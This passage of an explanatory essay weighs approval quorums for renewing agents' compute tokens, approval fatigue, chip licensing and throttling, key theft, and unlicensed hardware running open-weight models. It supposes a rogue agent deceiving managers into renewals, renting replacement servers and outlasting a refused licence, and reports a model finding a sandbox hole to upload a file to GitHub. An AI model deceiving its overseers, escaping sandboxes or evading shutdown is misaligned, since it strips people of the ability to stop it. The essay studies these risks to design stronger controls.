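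The other approvals still matter in case the agent finds another way to keep its access. At $2 an hour for each chip, $500 rents a replacement server for about 31 hours. A $50 limit would pay for about three hours, which gives staff a second chance to intervene.

Four-hour tokens need six renewals a day, or 2,190 a year. The next table compares ways of sharing the job, assuming that each manager misses 1% of renewals and that the agent can deceive each manager 10% of the time.

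| Who must approve | Accidental stops a year | Chance that the agent gets a renewal by deception |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 22 | 10% |
| Either of two | 0.2 | 19% |
| Both of two | 44 | 1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7 | 2.8% |

Requiring approval from two of three managers looks like the best compromise. But the figures depend on managers failing independently, and a convincing message sent to all three could deceive them at once.

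### Approval by habit

A manager who approves 2,190 harmless requests in a year will probably approve the next one without reading it. Attackers already exploit this. In 2022, an intruder with a stolen password repeatedly sent login requests to an Uber contractor until the contractor accepted one.

Approving renewals out of habit weakens the off-switch less than it seems. Each renewal gives people a chance to notice a problem and a way to stop the agent. A manager who approves out of habit will miss the problem, but can still refuse the next renewal if someone else reports it, as long as that person knows which manager to call.

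Asking people for approval less often also helps. OpenAI argues that checking actions one at a time is no longer enough when models work for hours or weeks, because no single action reveals where the work is heading. In one case where earlier models had given up, its model spent an hour finding a hole in a sandbox so that it could upload a file to GitHub. A person who reviews a day's work, a budget and a list of new accounts might recognise such a pattern, which someone approving hundreds of separate commands would probably miss.

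### Outages and abuse of a central switch

Systems that stop when they lack human approval will sometimes stop by accident, which may seriously harm a hospital that relies on one. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues against shutting chips down completely for a similar reason, since other programs share the machines and some threats don't justify a full halt. It proposes chips that can slow AI work by degrees. This would disrupt users less, though a slowed agent may still have time to finish a small file transfer.

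Longer licences reduce accidental stops but weaken human control. A chip that requests a new two-day licence every day always has at least a day left on its licence, so it keeps running through any network failure shorter than that. A rogue agent on the same chip can also run for at least a day after the authoriser refuses to renew the licence. Operators can reduce this conflict by keeping hospital systems on separate machines with long licences and giving autonomous agents short ones.

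Whoever controls chip licences could use them as a weapon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this political problem as more serious than the technical ones, because many states would refuse to let a foreign authority disable their chips. A thief who copied the private key could license any chip that accepts licences signed with it, and the public key in Petrie's design cannot be changed after manufacture. Destroying every copy of the private key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie's remedies include distributed backups and different keys for different batches of chips.

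Petrie also suggests dividing the authority among several parties, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with a quorum of states. If any k of n members can issue a licence, a thief needs k keys to unlock the chips, but n − k + 1 members can shut them all down by refusing to sign. With seven members and a threshold of five, three governments could switch off every licensed chip. Lowering the threshold to three would require five refusals for a shutdown, but a thief would then need only three keys. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so the members can't make both theft and blackmail harder without admitting more members.

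These risks are a good argument against a single switch for all the world's chips. They are a much weaker argument against a firm controlling its own tokens, breakers and parts store, because abuse of that control would affect only the firm and its customers.

### Copies outside the system

One objection to these designs is that anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it on a machine without the safeguards. The objection is correct for every design that depends on the owner's cooperation. A criminal won't install a token server that waits for a manager's approval, and OpenAI's Control Room isn't connected to a server in someone's garage.

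This objection is weaker against controls on the inputs that a copy of an open-weight model still needs. A provider can check a customer's identity whichever model the customer plans to run. A licensed chip counts operations whichever model it runs, so it would stop an open-weight model as readily as a closed one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours hardware rules partly for this reason, since it considers restrictions on distributing models counterproductive.

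Both replies cover mainly large models. Small models can already run on ordinary computers and Android TV boxes. The owners of these devices don't ask for identification, and no current proposal would require licenses for the chips. As small models improve, more agents will be able to use hardware that requires nobody's approval.
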